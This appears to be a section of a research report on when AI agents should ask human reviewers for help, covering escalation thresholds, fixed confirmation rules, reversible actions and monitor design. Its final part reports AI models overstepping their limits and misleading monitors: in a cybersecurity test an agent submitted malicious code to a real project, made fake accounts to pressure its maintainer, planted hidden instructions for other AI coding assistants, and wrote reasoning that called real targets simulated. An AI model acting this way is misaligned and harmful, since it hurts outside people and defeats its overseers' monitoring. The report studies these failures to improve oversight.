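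*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a definition that suits review better. It calls a step in a failed run critical if a different action there turns the failure into a success, and it checks this by running the alternative. Such a step has high stakes and the agent got it wrong, whereas a large gap guarantees only high stakes. Because the method needs a failed run, it can supply examples for training or testing a monitor but can't flag decisions during a run.

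*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) comes closest to measuring the benefit of review. It intervenes at every step of an agent's run, not only where a trigger fires, and records the effect of each intervention along with uncertainty scores from the token probabilities at that step. The results can therefore show steps where an intervention would have helped but no score was high. The interventions steer the model without involving a reviewer. If people supplied the corrections, the same design would estimate p × L × q directly, including cases where the correction made things worse.

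This research mainly uses step scores to train agents and diagnose their failures. Good results in those uses are a reason to try the scores in review, but they don't measure how many harmful actions a person using the scores would stop.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent can also estimate its own chance of being right and ask for help when that chance is low. The cost rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju requires the agent to have an accurate estimate and a suitable threshold, and they found that models differed widely in both.

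Their main tests used four kinds of binary prediction: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. To study the threshold separately, they told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half its decisions. Under the cost rule, that accuracy implies how much more heavily the model weighs an error than an escalation.

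| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |

Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. A team that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could therefore see far fewer requests for help without changing any instructions.

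Averages also hid large errors in the models' estimates of their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for an escalation, and counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

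| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost of an error stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked better. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained to calculate the expected cost from the accuracy figure in the prompt and compare it with the cost of escalating, it made almost no mistakes, even on the film decisions, which were not in its training data. When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% because the model used a made-up one.

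A working agent rarely gets a reliable figure for its accuracy. The prompts also stated the relative penalty for an error, which was the same for every decision within a test. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to apply a penalty rule, but not that it can tell a decision worth 100 from one worth 5, as a gap score should.

Shaikh extends the rule to an agent that can ask partway through its work, although it hands over to a stronger model instead of a person. At each step, the agent updates its estimated chance of success. In the simplest version, it hands over when this estimate falls below

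s − c/L + m × k/L

where s is the helper's chance of success, c the cost of the handover, L the loss from a wrong answer, m the number of steps left and k the cost of each step. With a perfect helper and no steps left, this becomes 1 − c/L, as in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule. If the helper succeeds 90% of the time and a handover costs 15% of the loss, the threshold at the end is 75%.

The simplest version tends to hand over tasks too soon because it ignores what the agent could learn by waiting. In a simulation, it handed over 62% of tasks at the first token. A version that accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40% in total and got more answers right, 96.0% compared with 93.4%.

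Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. The estimate came from token probabilities. At the start of an answer, it was barely better than chance at ranking a random success above a random failure, but by the end it ranked them correctly about 76% of the time. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through. Together the models solved 74.7% and generated slightly less text than the smaller model alone, because it abandoned many hopeless answers early.

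The larger model completed 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, or 56%, well below its overall success rate. Tasks that an agent fails tend to be hard for its helper too. A team that sets q by measuring reviewers on ordinary decisions will probably overestimate how well they do on flagged ones.

Confident mistakes are the main danger for any rule of this kind. Shaikh proves that, at the simple threshold, errors in the estimate add at most their average size times L, the cost of a wrong answer, to the expected cost. If a wrong answer costs 50 and the estimate is off by 0.1 on average, the extra cost is at most 5 per decision. In the simulation, when 30% of the failing cases looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases handed to reviewers also fell, from 47% to 37%.

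### Confirmation rules that need no estimate

Many developers avoid these estimates by fixing in advance which actions need approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organizations to define checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and user-set limits. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Other systems let the person approve, edit or reject a proposed tool call.

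A fixed rule and a gap score catch different problems. In the invented examples below, the gap is the chance of finishing the task after the best plausible action minus the chance after the worst.

| Proposed action | Gap | Can someone reverse it? | Gap score flags it | Rule for irreversible actions flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start repairing the wrong part of a program | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
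| Delete the only backups to free disk space | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Send a routine reply about a meeting | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Rename a variable | 0 | Yes | No | No |

Deleting the backups has a gap of zero because any large deletion would free the space, and the measure of success doesn't count the loss of the backups. The fixed rule catches this deletion without estimating anything. But the rule also stops the meeting reply, and many prompts of that kind lead to approval fatigue. It also fails to catch the mistaken repair, which could waste a day's work without doing anything permanent.

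It can also be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Deleting a folder of downloaded software packages looks alarming but is harmless, since the agent can download them again, while a command that discards unsaved code may look routine. A single call to run a script can hide both kinds of action. Turan's guard used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model's risk score for the rest. On the same 125 actions as in the fatigue simulation, it had to send nearly every safe action to review to catch every dangerous one. A stronger scoring model helped a little, but the guard could still safely approve only a small share of the actions.

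A team can reduce this problem by making more actions reversible. The agent could move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or leave emails in a queue for ten minutes before sending them. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that someone can undo each group as a unit. These measures reduce the loss from a mistake, so they work even when nobody has estimated that loss correctly. The team can then require confirmation only for actions that still can't be undone, and use step scores to look for serious mistakes in the rest.

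### Can the agent report its own stakes?

The simplest approach would be to ask the agent how much harm an action could do. A capable language model can identify many possible harms, including ones its task reward leaves out. The AISI investigation tested whether this knowledge determines what a model does.

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. It referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

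Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. They edited its summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four pieces added, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 pieces added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

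Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested. The size of the discrepancy between the models' answers and actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a discrepancy in three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5).

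These results weaken the case for self-escalation. An agent that can recognise the stakes when asked may not consider them while it pursues a difficult task, so it may never ask for help. In runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. A monitor that relied on such remarks would miss many attacks. When the remark did appear, the model often went on to say that its targets were simulated, which could lead a monitor that trusted the reasoning to ignore the attack.

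A more promising approach is for a monitor to pause the agent before a consequential action, give another copy of the model the same record, and ask who might suffer if the action went ahead. In the AISI experiment, models answered such questions correctly once the record contained enough evidence. With less evidence, Mythos 5 often answered wrongly, and every model gave some invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. A copy of the agent is likely to repeat the agent's misreading, so the monitor should preferably ask a different model and give it evidence that the agent didn't select.

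If the agent receives the monitor's answer only as advice, it may go ahead anyway, as Mythos 5 sometimes did despite an explicit instruction in its own notes. A program outside the agent's control should therefore hold the action until the monitor or a person approves it. For an action such as submitting code to a stranger's project, a fixed rule can impose the same hold without relying on a model to judge whether the stranger is real.
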